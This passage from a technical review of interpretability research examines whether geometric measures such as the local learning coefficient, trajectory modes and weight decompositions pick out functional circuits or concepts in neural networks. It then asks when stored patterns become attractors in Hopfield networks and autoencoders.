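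Here the LLC helped to predict which strategy a network would learn, but Wang and Murfet had to use the excluded strings to find out which one each network had learned. As with the clusters of BERT classifiers, the strategy is one yes-or-no fact about a whole task.

### A known circuit in a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues provide the most careful comparison for large language models. They first worked out how Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets, without using any geometry. They ablated each of the model's 144 components by setting its output to zero, and measured the effect. These components are the attention heads and the MLPs (the blocks of ordinary neurons between layers of attention). With further tests, they identified a circuit of 26 components in five stages.

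The circuit uses information about which brackets are still open and of what type, which qualifies as a concept. When Ji and colleagues removed the directions that encode this information from the components that write it, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of directions of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

They then measured the geometry around each component at all 154 checkpoints and compared it with the effect of ablating that component. At the end of training, LLC estimates and ablation effects ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The table shows how closely the two measures changed together during training. It gives median correlations between their changes from one checkpoint to the next, after controlling for the model's overall loss, weight size and training step.

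| Measure of a component | Correlation with its own ablation effect | Correlation with the typical effect across all components |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when its output is scaled up or down | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature follows a trend that the whole model shares, so we can learn little from it about any one component. The last measure is specific to each component, but its high correlation is unsurprising because the measure and ablation are versions of the same test. Ablation scales a component's output down to zero, and this measure is the effect of scaling it slightly.

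The count of constrained directions is the closest of the three to an LLC, and it is also fairly specific. But it hardly tracks a component's own effect inside the bracket circuit, where it would be most useful. The correlation was 0.09 there, compared with 0.47 outside the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that components in the circuit become more important by acting more strongly along directions the data already constrains, which doesn't change the count.

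Their results also raise doubts about the sampler, SGLD. At standard settings, it moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times the weight's typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Estimates made this way therefore partly describe the loss around networks that behave differently from the trained one. Strengthening the pull toward the trained weights enough to prevent this made the sample reflect almost nothing but that pull.

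Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their own samples to a region where the predictions hardly change. There, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the LLC estimate. At $n\beta/\gamma = 10{,}000$, the correction for the loss's departure from a parabola was typically 0.03% of the estimate. An LLC estimate from samples close to the trained model is in practice a count of sharply curved directions, and the more distinctive parts of singular learning theory add almost nothing to it.

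Samples further from the trained weights might still be informative. The SGLD estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the model's representation of the distance to the last open bracket, while none of the local measures correlated with it. This is hard to interpret because the sampled networks no longer make the same predictions.

Components can also have overlapping functions. The eight attention heads in the first layer compensate for one another, so ablating all of them together does far more damage than the separate ablations would suggest. The summed curvature of the eight heads correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03).

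All of this comes from one model and one artificial task. When Ji and colleagues tested brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified the circuit, the final correlation between LLC estimates and ablation effects dropped from 0.64 to 0.16. The measurements also cover only whole heads and MLPs, and one head may take part in many computations. To connect geometry to a single concept, we would need to divide the weights more finely, as weight-decomposition methods try to do.

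## Do particular directions in weight space carry particular functions?

In small networks, some directions in weight space do carry particular functions. Researchers have built toy networks that do several jobs, then split their weights into directions that each do one job. In another experiment, a small transformer failed to learn its task when its weights couldn't move along one direction. The evidence from language models is much weaker. Twenty directions account for most of the change in one small model's outputs over training, but we don't know what any of them does.

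"Direction" here can mean either a direction in which the weights moved during training or a component of the finished weights. The two can differ greatly, even in a network with only two weights.

### Most of the gradient, little of the progress

A classifier with a million weights could move in a million independent directions. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that after a short initial period, nearly all of the gradient lies in about as many directions as there are classes. For a task with $k$ classes, the Hessian tends to have $k$ eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest. If $g_{\text{top}}$ is the part of the gradient $g$ that lies in the span of the $k$ matching eigenvectors, the fraction

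$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\|g_{\text{top}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

starts small and quickly rises to nearly 1. This happened in a network trained on handwritten digits and in two image networks trained on CIFAR-10. The span also changed little over long stretches of training, so Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly inside it.

Even if it did, these directions would be poor candidates for concepts. Individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the span, so an eigenvector at one step may not match any eigenvector a little later. Networks trained on random labels also showed the effect. Gur-Ari and colleagues used a related measure that is at most 1 and is about 0.87 for a random vector in the span. The networks trained on random labels scored 0.86, and the others between 0.89 and 0.99.

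Learning doesn't happen mostly inside the span of the top directions, either. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) trained networks normally until the gradient lay almost entirely in the top directions. When they then removed the rest of every update, the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the part in the top directions, which was most of the update, training continued as well as before. In one image network they made the switch at a training accuracy of only 53%, so the effect isn't limited to the end of training.

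Song and colleagues explain this with a loss of two weights, $L = \tfrac12(1000x^2 + y^2)$, a valley with steep sides along $x$ and a gentle slope along $y$. The two minibatches have losses $L + 100xy$ and $L - 100xy$. At a step size of 0.0001, the noise from sampling them keeps $x$ jittering at a distance of about $0.023y$ from the valley floor. The slope there is about $23y$ along $x$ and only $y$ along $y$, so the steep direction contains 99.8% of the gradient's squared length. But the jitter along $x$ cancels out over many steps, and only movement along $y$ makes lasting progress. Without the noise, $x$ goes to zero and the gradient points along $y$. In real networks, too, the gradient stopped pointing mostly along the top directions soon after Song and colleagues switched from minibatches to the full dataset.

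This is a two-dimensional version of the river valley from research on learning rates, and later experiments fit it. *BSFA* (2025) reports that rescaling the updates in the top directions mainly affects how stable training is, while rescaling the others changes its speed. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026), several copies of a network trained separately and periodically averaged their weights. Training stalled or diverged when the averaged updates could move only in the top directions. According to *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations*, the role of the top directions is to control sharpness rather than to reduce the loss.

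Training can work in a small set of directions if they are chosen differently. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chooses them by how a shift in the starting weights changes the final weights. A small network trained well when restricted to about 300 of the directions in which training shrinks such shifts, but it needed about 4,000 of the directions in which training leaves them unchanged. The 300 directions together carry the whole task, but this result doesn't show whether any single direction carries part of it.

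### Why few dimensions may mean nothing

Researchers often save the weights throughout a run and plot them along their first two or three principal components. These plots tend to show a smooth curve that contains most of the variance, as if training had found a few important directions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that a path with no important directions looks the same. For a long random walk in a space with far more dimensions than steps, the $k$-th component contains a share

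$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third, and the projected path is a smooth curve. The reason is that each position is the sum of all the earlier steps. Positions close in time are therefore similar, and the slowest changes dominate the variance. When they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

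Evidence that many different networks share the same few dimensions would be more convincing. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, found something like this, but in the networks' predictions rather than their weights. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, random start and other settings, and saved 151,407 models during training. They described each model by the probabilities it gave to the classes of all 50,000 training images, which makes 450,000 independent numbers. Three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure in the distances between models, and 50 preserved 98%.

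A single random walk would score about 92% on the same measure, so the 76% isn't remarkable by itself. But separate random walks would spread apart, and these runs stayed close together. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path when they trained on the true ones. Part of the agreement comes from the set-up, because nearly every run starts close to equal probabilities for all classes and ends close to the correct labels. But the runs also shared a detour from the shortest route between those two points, which the set-up doesn't explain. Mao and colleagues suggest that the detour may come from learning easy images before confusing ones.

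None of this identifies a direction in weight space. A fully connected network and a vision transformer don't even have the same weight space.

### From movement to outputs

To connect a direction of movement with a function, we have to measure what moving along it does to the outputs. *Mode Dynamics* does this for the trajectory modes of a recorded run. These are the singular directions of the changes between saved weights, so each change $v_t$ is a sum of movements $a_{k,t}$ along the fixed modes $u_k$:

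$$v_t = \sum_k a_{k,t}\,u_k .$$

These modes are computed from the steps rather than the positions, so they avoid the problem that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein describe. The steps of a random walk in a very high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so 50 steps of equal length would spread evenly over 50 modes.

The next quantity is the effect of each mode on the output. Let $J(x,\theta)$ contain the derivative of every output with respect to every weight, for an input $x$ and weights $\theta$. Moving one unit along $u_k$ changes the output by about $J(x,\theta)\,u_k$. Multiplying this by the actual movement and adding up the modes approximates the change in output over the interval:

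$$\Delta f_t(x) \approx \sum_k a_{k,t}\, J(x,\theta_t)\, u_k .$$

Adding up the changes from each interval gives the change over the whole run. Honarvar then keeps only the leading modes and checks how much of that change remains.

The derivatives have to be recomputed as the weights change, because the same movement can have different effects at different times. In the copying network, the run from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1) has a single mode that points up the diagonal. Moving along it raises the output for $x = 1$ at a rate of 0.14 per unit at the start and 1.41 per unit at the end. The weights travel 1.27 units, so using the starting rate throughout would predict a rise of 0.18, but the output rises by 0.99. In Honarvar's experiments, reconstructions that used only the starting derivatives also got steadily worse as training went on.

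In the simplest of these experiments, Honarvar trained 15 networks with one hidden layer to learn the function $\sin x$, using three widths and five random seeds for each. After 20,000 passes through the data, ten modes reconstructed the learned change with an average $R^2$ of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess. A network with 64 hidden neurons has 193 weights and one mode per weight, so ten modes are about 5% of the total. Sets of ten random directions reconstructed the change poorly. The reconstruction from modes became less accurate and more variable later in training.

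### Counting modes

Honarvar also measures how evenly the modes contribute. If $\rho_k$ is mode $k$'s share of the squared effects on the output, the effective number of modes is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k \rho_k^2}.$$

Ten equal modes give a value of 10, and two modes with shares of 90% and 10% give 1.2. Honarvar compared this value across 675 small transformers, 225 on each of three tasks. All reached perfect accuracy on their training data.

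| Task | What the network has to do | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Repeat the last symbol | 3.8 |
| Induction | Find an earlier copy of the last symbol and give the one that followed it | 11.0 |
| Random labels | Memorise an arbitrary answer for each sequence | 13.0 |

The number of modes depends on the task, but it isn't a count of concepts. The random-label task uses the most modes even though it has no rule to learn, and induction uses 11 for a single rule. The count also depends on the method. The table uses the effects at one stage of training, but when Honarvar used each mode's net effect over several stages, the effective number was about 2 in one of the induction settings.

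A few modes can be enough to produce the right answers even when the output scores are still inaccurate. In the smallest version of the tasks, one mode was enough to reproduce all of the trained network's answers on induction and two on copying, while nearly ten were needed on random labels. These figures come from the training sequences, so they don't show whether the same modes would work on new ones.

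### Blocking the leading modes

Honarvar tested whether learning depends on a few modes by blocking them during training, since rebuilding the outputs from those modes doesn't show that it does. The test trained a transformer with 13,472 weights on 864 sequences from the induction task and held out another 216. After a normal run, Honarvar found the modes with the largest effects on the output. Honarvar then retrained the model from the same starting weights, removing the part of every gradient along one, three or five of these modes so that the weights could never move in those directions.

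One control blocked modes from the same run that moved the weights by a similar amount but affected the output less. The other blocked the leading modes after shuffling their entries within each weight matrix, which keeps how much each matrix moves but changes which weights move together. The table gives accuracy on the held-out sequences after 7,000 steps, averaged over five seeds.

| Blocked directions | One | Three | Five |
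|---|---|---|---|
| Leading modes | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar movement | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Shuffled leading modes | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Accuracy was 95.7% without blocking, but close to chance with the leading modes blocked. Guessing at random among the three symbols in each sequence other than the repeated one would give 33%.

This is good evidence that the leading modes matter, and much stronger evidence than a reconstruction. But the controls are weaker tests than they appear. A shuffled mode is close to a random direction among 13,472, and the network can easily function without one of those. The modes with similar movement are a better comparison, and blocking them did lower accuracy somewhat. However, if a leading mode moved the weights far more than any other, the control mode matched to it would have moved them far less.

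Blocking might also only delay learning. Between step 7,000 and the end of training at step 10,000, average accuracy rose from 21.5% to 35.6% with three modes blocked and from 38.6% to 48.3% with five. The damage also doesn't increase steadily with the number of blocked modes, as it would if each mode added a further piece of the rule. And because the network has only one task, we can't tell whether the leading modes carry induction in particular or whether blocking them would hinder learning no matter what the task was. Training a network on two tasks would let us test this.

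### A language model's training path

Honarvar applied the method to the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using 51 of its public checkpoints, which give 50 intervals and so 50 modes. Honarvar ranked the modes by their effects on one set of texts, then used the top 20 to rebuild the change in the model's next-token scores on texts not used in the ranking. The $R^2$ was 0.967. Shuffling the weights that the modes act on gave a negative $R^2$, even with all 50 modes.

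However, the word piece with the highest rebuilt score was never the one the trained model scored highest. $R^2$ weights all 50,304 word pieces equally, whereas a prediction depends only on which one scores highest. With an $R^2$ of 0.967, the typical error in a score is about 18% of the typical change, so with this many word pieces, a wrong one can easily score highest.

Agreement improved with more checkpoints. With 101 checkpoints and 80 of the resulting 100 modes, the rebuilt scores gave the same first choice as the trained model 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the complete updates, which weren't split into modes. So the 20 modes that Honarvar left out, which had the smallest overall effects on the output, still determined about a third of the predictions. If the model's knowledge of a particular word depends on these weak modes, the leading modes could have a high $R^2$ without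 capturing that knowledge.

How far the weights move along a mode is also a poor guide to how much that mode affects the output. The five modes with the largest effects on the output gave an $R^2$ of 0.73, while the five along which the weights moved furthest gave 0.13. In an image autoencoder, 50 modes that accounted for less than half of the total movement reproduced the change in output with an $R^2$ of 0.91 on new images.

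*Mode Dynamics* is the work of one independent researcher, and its modes are hard to treat as fixed objects. They are available only after a run, and they can change a good deal depending on when the weights are saved. In an induction experiment, Honarvar compared the five leading modes from saves every 100 steps with those from saves every 1,000 steps. The overlap between the two spans was 0.53, where 1 would mean they were identical. Rescaling a weight can also change the modes. If we write the first weight of the copying network as $a' = 10a$, the network and its training path stay the same, but the mode that pointed up the diagonal now points almost entirely along $a'$.

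Honarvar doesn't name any of the modes or trace them to parts of the network, and hasn't tested whether the same ones recur in other runs. So these directions have measured effects, and for one task they play a causal role in learning, but they aren't concepts in any sense a person could recognise.

### Splitting the finished weights

Another approach ignores the training run and looks for parts within the finished weights. It builds on the degeneracy that singular learning theory studies. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) argue in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* that if many changes to the weights make no difference over all the data, even more should make no difference on any one part of it. For example, a weight that the network uses only for addition is a degenerate direction on every division problem. We could therefore try to split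 the weights into parts so that each input needs only a few of them.

Braun and colleagues introduced one way to do this in 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each the size of the whole network:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c .$$

Training adjusts the components to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights. For any input, the few components with the largest estimated influence on the output must reproduce that output without the others. Each component must be simpler than the whole network, which in practice means its matrices have low rank.

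The toy model of superposition is a natural test because we know its parts. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, so the weights that encode and decode that feature should form one component. Braun and colleagues recovered the known parts of this network and a few other small ones, but their method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to use on larger models.

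Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey proposed stochastic parameter decomposition, which replaces the earlier method's influence estimates with random changes to the weights. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a small helper network to predict how much each piece matters for a given input. It then scales down the pieces by random amounts, with larger reductions allowed for pieces predicted to matter less, and requires the output to stay the same. This is a more direct test of whether a piece matters, because a piece that is irrelevant to an input should be removable in any amount and in any combination with other irrelevant pieces. The method recovered known parts more accurately than its predecessor, but the toy networks it was tested on were only slightly larger.

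### Directions that affect only some inputs

Chrisman and colleagues' own method, local loss landscape decomposition, splits gradients instead of weights. For each input, it compares the network's output with a reference, the output for another input chosen at random, and computes the gradient of the difference with respect to all the weights. This gradient shows which changes to the weights would move the output towards the reference or away from it. Changing a part of the network that plays no role for this input has no effect on the output, so the gradient has no component there.

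The method learns a set of directions that can rebuild these gradients a few at a time. Writing $G$ for the gradient, it minimises

$$\frac{\|G - V_{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\, V_{\text{in}}\,G\|}{\|G\|} .$$

$V_{\text{in}}$ converts the gradient into one number per direction, $\Lambda$ keeps the largest 10% of these numbers across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero, and $V_{\text{out}}$ converts the result back into a gradient. The columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ are the learned directions, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks.

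The directions are meaningful because only a few numbers are kept for each gradient. In a network that outputs $ax_1$ and $bx_2$, where only one input is ever active at a time, the gradient points along $a$ when $x_1$ is active and along $b$ when $x_2$ is active. Either $a$ or $b$ alone is therefore enough to rebuild each gradient. The directions $a + b$ and $a - b$ span the same plane, but rebuilding any of these gradients would take both. If the two inputs are equally common and strong, a singular value decomposition doesn't single out the first pair, just as it can't separate modes of equal strength in a linear network.

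Chrisman and colleagues tested the method on toy networks with known parts.

| Toy network | What it recovered | Error in the rebuilt gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Five features in two hidden values | One direction per feature | 19% |
| Ten inputs through five hidden values, with each output a different mixture of the inputs | One direction per input, from which they could estimate the mixture ($r^2 = 0.92$) | 6.4% |
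| Squares of five numbers, through four hidden layers | One direction per number | 32% |

The second network tests overlapping parts more realistically, because a single weight in it can serve several inputs at once. In another version, groups of five inputs were always active together. The method found one direction per group and left its spare directions unused.

Chrisman and colleagues also moved the weights along individual directions. In the network that squares numbers, moving along one direction mainly changed the output for one number, even when they moved the weights fairly far. In the first network, they could switch a feature off completely this way. In these small networks, then, particular directions carry particular functions that the researchers could identify.

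The method needs the number of directions to be chosen in advance, though. With three directions for the five squares, it found three of the numbers and missed two. We can tell what is missing in a toy network, but we wouldn't be able to in a language model.

The largest language model they tried has 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. They split one of its attention layers into 100 directions and looked at the text on which each had the largest effect. One mainly affected the score for "you" as the next word after "Thank". Another had its largest effects after "Once upon", and a third after phrases such as "shook his", where it affected the score for "head". Most of the directions seemed to have a recognisable theme. In one block of an image classifier, some directions responded to animal faces, colours or backgrounds, but many were harder to interpret and 40% were never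 used.

Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that these results are preliminary. The error in the rebuilt gradients was 40% for the language model and 23% for the image classifier, so the directions miss much of what affects the outputs. They also didn't test whether moving the weights along the "Thank" direction changes that prediction without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour, and the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. A direction that raises the probability of "you" after "Thank" may also reflect little more than a common pair of words, much like the simplest data modes in the Pile.

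### Three directions for one function

These kinds of direction can differ widely, as the copying network shows. In the run from (2, 0.1) to (2.06, 0.49), the network learns a single function. The table lists three candidates for the direction that carries it, each scaled to length 1 and rounded.

| Question | Direction $(a, b)$ |
|---|---|
| Along which direction did the weights mostly move? | (0.1, 1.0) |
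| In which direction would a small change now affect the output most? | (0.2, 1.0) |
| In which direction do the finished weights lie? | (1.0, 0.2) |

*Mode Dynamics* answers the first question, and local loss landscape decomposition answers the second. Parameter decomposition answers the third, because one function should need only one component.

The trajectory mode almost leaves out $a$, because $a$ started, by chance, close to 2 and hardly had to move. But the finished network depends on $a$ completely, since setting it to zero makes the output zero for every input. In larger networks, too, training can build a function around weights that happened to be useful from the start, and a record of how the weights moved would understate the importance of those weights.

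The second and third answers can also change while the function stays the same. If we move the trained weights along the curve of solutions to (1, 1), both directions become (0.7, 0.7). So even when a direction carries a function, it does so only in combination with the current values of the other weights.

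## When is a stored pattern an attractor of the network's activity?

A stored pattern is an attractor when the network runs in a loop, the loop leaves the pattern unchanged, and small deviations from it shrink away over repeated passes. Hopfield networks have this property by design, and some autoencoders acquire it through training. Other networks can store information without it, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, even though no loop would ever lead back to "Paris". In all these cases, the weights are fixed and only the activity changes.

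### A memory with four neurons

In a Hopfield network, every neuron connects to every other. In the simplest version each neuron is either 1 or −1. To store the pattern $p = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, we give the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ the weight $p_ip_j$, which is positive if the two neurons agree in the pattern and negative if they disagree. This is the outer product $pp^\top$. We then set the diagonal to zero so that no neuron influences itself:

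$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & 0 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 0 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In an update, each neuron multiplies the states of the others by the weights, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. If the network starts from $(1, -1, -1, -1)$, where the second neuron is wrong, the totals are $(1, 3, -1, -1)$, so the new state is the stored pattern, $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. Further updates don't change it. A network that recovers a whole pattern from a damaged or partial version is called an associative memory.

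The reversed pattern, $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$, is also an attractor, because reversing every neuron reverses every total. For example, $(-1, 1, 1, 1)$ goes to $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$ in one update. Each of the two attractors attracts the four states that differ from it in one neuron. The other six of the 16 possible states differ from each attractor in two neurons. If all neurons update at once, each of these six states flips to its opposite and back forever. If the neurons update one at a time, the first neuron to change determines which attractor the network reaches.

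Physicists describe recall with an energy function, $E = -\tfrac12 s^\top W s$ for a state $s$. Here the energy is −6 at the two attractors, 0 at their neighbours and 2 at the halfway states, and it never rises when neurons update one at a time. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes recall in newer networks as gradient descent on such a function, which changes the network's activity instead of its weights. If half of an image is missing, the network can hold the known pixels fixed and adjust the others to lower the energy.

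### Patterns that nobody stored

To store several patterns, we add up their outer products. The patterns then interfere with each other, which can create attractors that match none of them. These are called spurious attractors.

For example, take three patterns over 24 neurons, chosen so that each of the eight possible combinations of three signs occurs at three neurons. All three patterns are attractors, but so is their majority vote, the state in which each neuron takes the sign it has in at least two of the patterns. Every neuron's total in this state is at least 9 in size. One wrong neuron changes another neuron's total by at most 6, so the next update corrects the error. The majority vote agrees with each stored pattern at 18 of the 24 neurons.

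Whether the majority vote counts as a mistake depends on what the patterns represent. If they are unrelated, it is a false memory. If they are three noisy pictures of the letter A, it may be a cleaner A than any of them, and we would call it a prototype.

### Memories that appear and vanish during learning

We set the weights of the four-neuron network in one step. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) studies how attractors form while a network learns. The network has 81 neurons with continuous values and learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together. There is no loss function, so the network does not learn by gradient descent.

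The network received six random patterns in turn, each for 12 time units, over 6,000 time units. The weights started so close to zero that the network had no memories. To find which memories existed at a given moment, Essex and colleagues froze the weights, removed the input and looked for the states where the activity settled.

They found that memories form and disappear through bifurcations. A bifurcation is an abrupt change in a system's resting states as some quantity changes smoothly. Two neurons that excite each other with weight $w$ are enough to produce one:

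$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + w\tanh x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + w\tanh x_1 .$$

When $w$ is between 0 and 1, all activity dies away, and zero is the only attractor. As $w$ passes 1, zero becomes unstable and two new attractors split off from it, one with both neurons positive and one with both negative. They are at ±0.55 when $w = 1.1$ and at ±1.92 when $w = 2$. The number of attractors jumps from one to two even if the weight changes gradually.

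Bifurcations can also remove attractors. The 81-neuron network sometimes lost a memory abruptly while it was still learning the same six patterns. It also lost old memories when Essex and colleagues switched it to a new set of patterns, which is what "catastrophic forgetting" usually means. They traced both kinds of loss to the same bifurcations.

The weights of this network kept oscillating during training for as long as patterns arrived, but once the weights were frozen, the network's activity still had attractors. The activity can therefore have stable states even if the weights never reach a fixed point during training.

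Essex and colleagues also argue that all the weights together contain all the memories, and that nobody can calculate a single memory from the weights alone. The second claim is too strong for our four-neuron network, where we can calculate the pattern from $W$, up to a reversal of sign. But when many patterns overlap in the same weights, running the network may be the practical way to find one of them. In such a network, the attractor is a more natural candidate for "the stored pattern" than any part of the weights.

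### An autoencoder fed its own output

Because an autoencoder's output has the same form as its input, we can feed the output back in and repeat:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t).$$

A training example that the network reproduces exactly is a fixed point of this loop, but it may not be an attractor. Suppose the input is a single number and the only training example is 1. All three functions in this table reproduce it exactly.

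| Function | Slope at 1 | First three passes from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 + 0.5x$ | 0.5 | 1.05, 1.025, 1.0125 |
| $x$ | 1 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 |
| $2x - 1$ | 2 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 |

Only the first function makes 1 an attractor, because its slope there is less than 1 in size. For an image, the Jacobian $J$ takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. If $\delta$ is a small error in a stored image $x^*$, then

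$$f(x^* + \delta) \approx x^* + J\delta ,$$

and after $k$ passes the error is about $J^k\delta$. This goes to zero for every small error if all eigenvalues of $J$ are less than 1 in absolute value. If any eigenvalue is greater than 1 in absolute value, some errors grow and the image isn't an attractor.

Every input to the copying network from earlier is a fixed point, but none is an attractor because the network's Jacobian is exactly 1. The same is true of any autoencoder that reproduces every possible image, so an autoencoder with attractors must fail to copy some images.

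### Five hundred photographs

In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler trained an autoencoder with ten layers of 1,024 neurons on 500 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels until the error was below $10^{-8}$. They computed the network's Jacobian at each photograph and found that every eigenvalue was less than 1 in absolute value, so all 500 photographs were attractors, although no term in the loss rewarded this.

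When they added noise to a training photograph or covered part of it with coloured squares, the loop often restored the original almost exactly. It still succeeded much more often than expected by chance when they corrupted half of the image. When it failed, it sometimes converged to a different training photograph with similar content.

They also searched for spurious attractors by starting the loop from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found none. Some of their other networks did have spurious attractors. A single pass can be misleading, because in a network that stored 2,000 handwritten digits, one pass could return a new digit almost unchanged, but repeated passes turned it into one of the training digits.

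Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that an arbitrary fixed point in $d$ dimensions has a chance of about $1/2^d$ of being an attractor. This formula greatly overstates how surprising it is that all 500 photographs became attractors. A colour photograph of this size has 12,288 numbers, which would make the chance extremely small. But every image has to pass through layers of 1,024 neurons, so at least 11,264 of the eigenvalues are zero whatever the network learns. The other 1,024 still need an explanation.

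Attractors appeared across six nonlinearities, five optimisers and five ranges of starting weights, whenever training reached a low enough loss. They also appeared in convolutional and recurrent networks, but the number of examples that became attractors depended strongly on network size. The table gives this number for networks trained on 100 handwritten digits.

| Hidden layers | 128 neurons per layer | 256 neurons | 512 neurons |
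|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

Training continued until every network reached the same tiny error, so even the networks in the first row reproduce all 100 digits almost perfectly. In that sense they have stored the digits, but the loop doesn't bring back any of them.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues then trained networks to output the next image in a sequence instead of the same image. One network learned 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie*. When its output was repeatedly fed back as input, starting from random noise, it produced all the frames in order. The activity of such a network keeps changing, but it returns to the same cycle after a disturbance, so the cycle is an attractor, although no single frame is.

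Cycles were also easier to store. A network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons stored none of the 100 digits as individual attractors, but it stored all 100 as one long sequence. The Jacobian of a full trip around the cycle is the product of the Jacobians of its steps, so a step that shrinks errors can make up for one that enlarges them. If one step multiplies an error by 1.2 and the next by 0.5, the two together multiply it by 0.6.

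### Why training produces attractors

For a single training example $x$ of length 1, Radhakrishnan and colleagues could solve for the trained weights. They considered a network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons and a nonlinearity $\phi$. If the starting weights have a suitable form, all the neurons stay identical under gradient flow. Each ends up with an incoming weight $v$ and an outgoing weight $u$ along the direction of $x$. If the input is $cx$, the output is then

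$$f(cx) = k\,u\,\phi(vc)\,x .$$

To reproduce $x$, the network needs $k\,u\,\phi(v) = 1$. Taking the derivative with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ and using this condition gives the one eigenvalue that can differ from zero:

$$\lambda = \frac{v\,\phi'(v)}{\phi(v)} .$$

With two hidden neurons, the sigmoid function $\phi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and all starting weights equal to 1, training ends at $u \approx 0.697$ and $v \approx 0.929$. The eigenvalue is 0.263, so if an input is slightly too strong, each pass removes about three quarters of the error. The weights $v = -2$ and $u = 4.19$ also reproduce $x$ exactly, but their eigenvalue is −1.76, so errors grow. Whether the example is an attractor therefore depends on which exact solution training reaches.

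For a ReLU with a positive $v$, the formula gives exactly 1, because scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Attractors in ReLU networks must therefore depend on something the formula leaves out, such as the bias, a constant that most networks add to each neuron's input.

Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, extended the theory to several training examples by letting the layers become infinitely wide. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than ¼, so a network with random weights tends to shrink the differences between its inputs. Before training, a two-layer network multiplies a small difference by at most about ½, and deeper networks shrink differences more. Under certain conditions, training on one example hardly changes the Jacobian, so the example becomes an attractor.

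Whether several stored examples become attractors depends on the size of the inputs. A sigmoid is nearly straight around zero, so for small inputs the network is close to a linear map plus a constant. If such a map reproduces two images, it also reproduces every blend of them. An error that moves one image a little towards the other therefore doesn't shrink, and the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 1. Larger inputs reach the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the network can reproduce both images without reproducing the blends. Jiang and Pehlevan found that attractors form for large inputs but not for small ones, and their simulations agreed.

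Multiplying every pixel by the same number before training could therefore determine whether the images become attractors, even though their content stays the same. The theory also implies that a network in the infinitely wide limit can acquire attractors while learning essentially no new internal features, because its weights barely move from their random starting values. This is a more awkward result for the idea that attractors are concepts.

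### From examples to prototypes

The networks so far had few enough training images to memorise them. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, looked at autoencoders more generally. An encoder $E$ turns an image into a code $z$, which usually has fewer numbers than the image, and a decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. They ran the loop on the codes:

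$$z_{t+1} = E(D(z_t)).$$

We can draw an arrow from each code $z$ to $E(D(z))$. These arrows form the latent vector field. At an attractor, the arrow has zero length, and following the arrows from nearby codes leads to it. Fumero and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages attractors because small starting weights, weight decay, short codes and noise added to the inputs tend to make the map shrink differences.

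They trained 30 autoencoders on three image datasets, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. They decoded each attractor into an image and measured its similarity to the closest training image. With codes of up to 16 numbers, the attractors closely resembled training images and the networks did poorly on new images. With longer codes, the resemblance weakened and performance on new images improved. Training on fewer images made the resemblance stronger.

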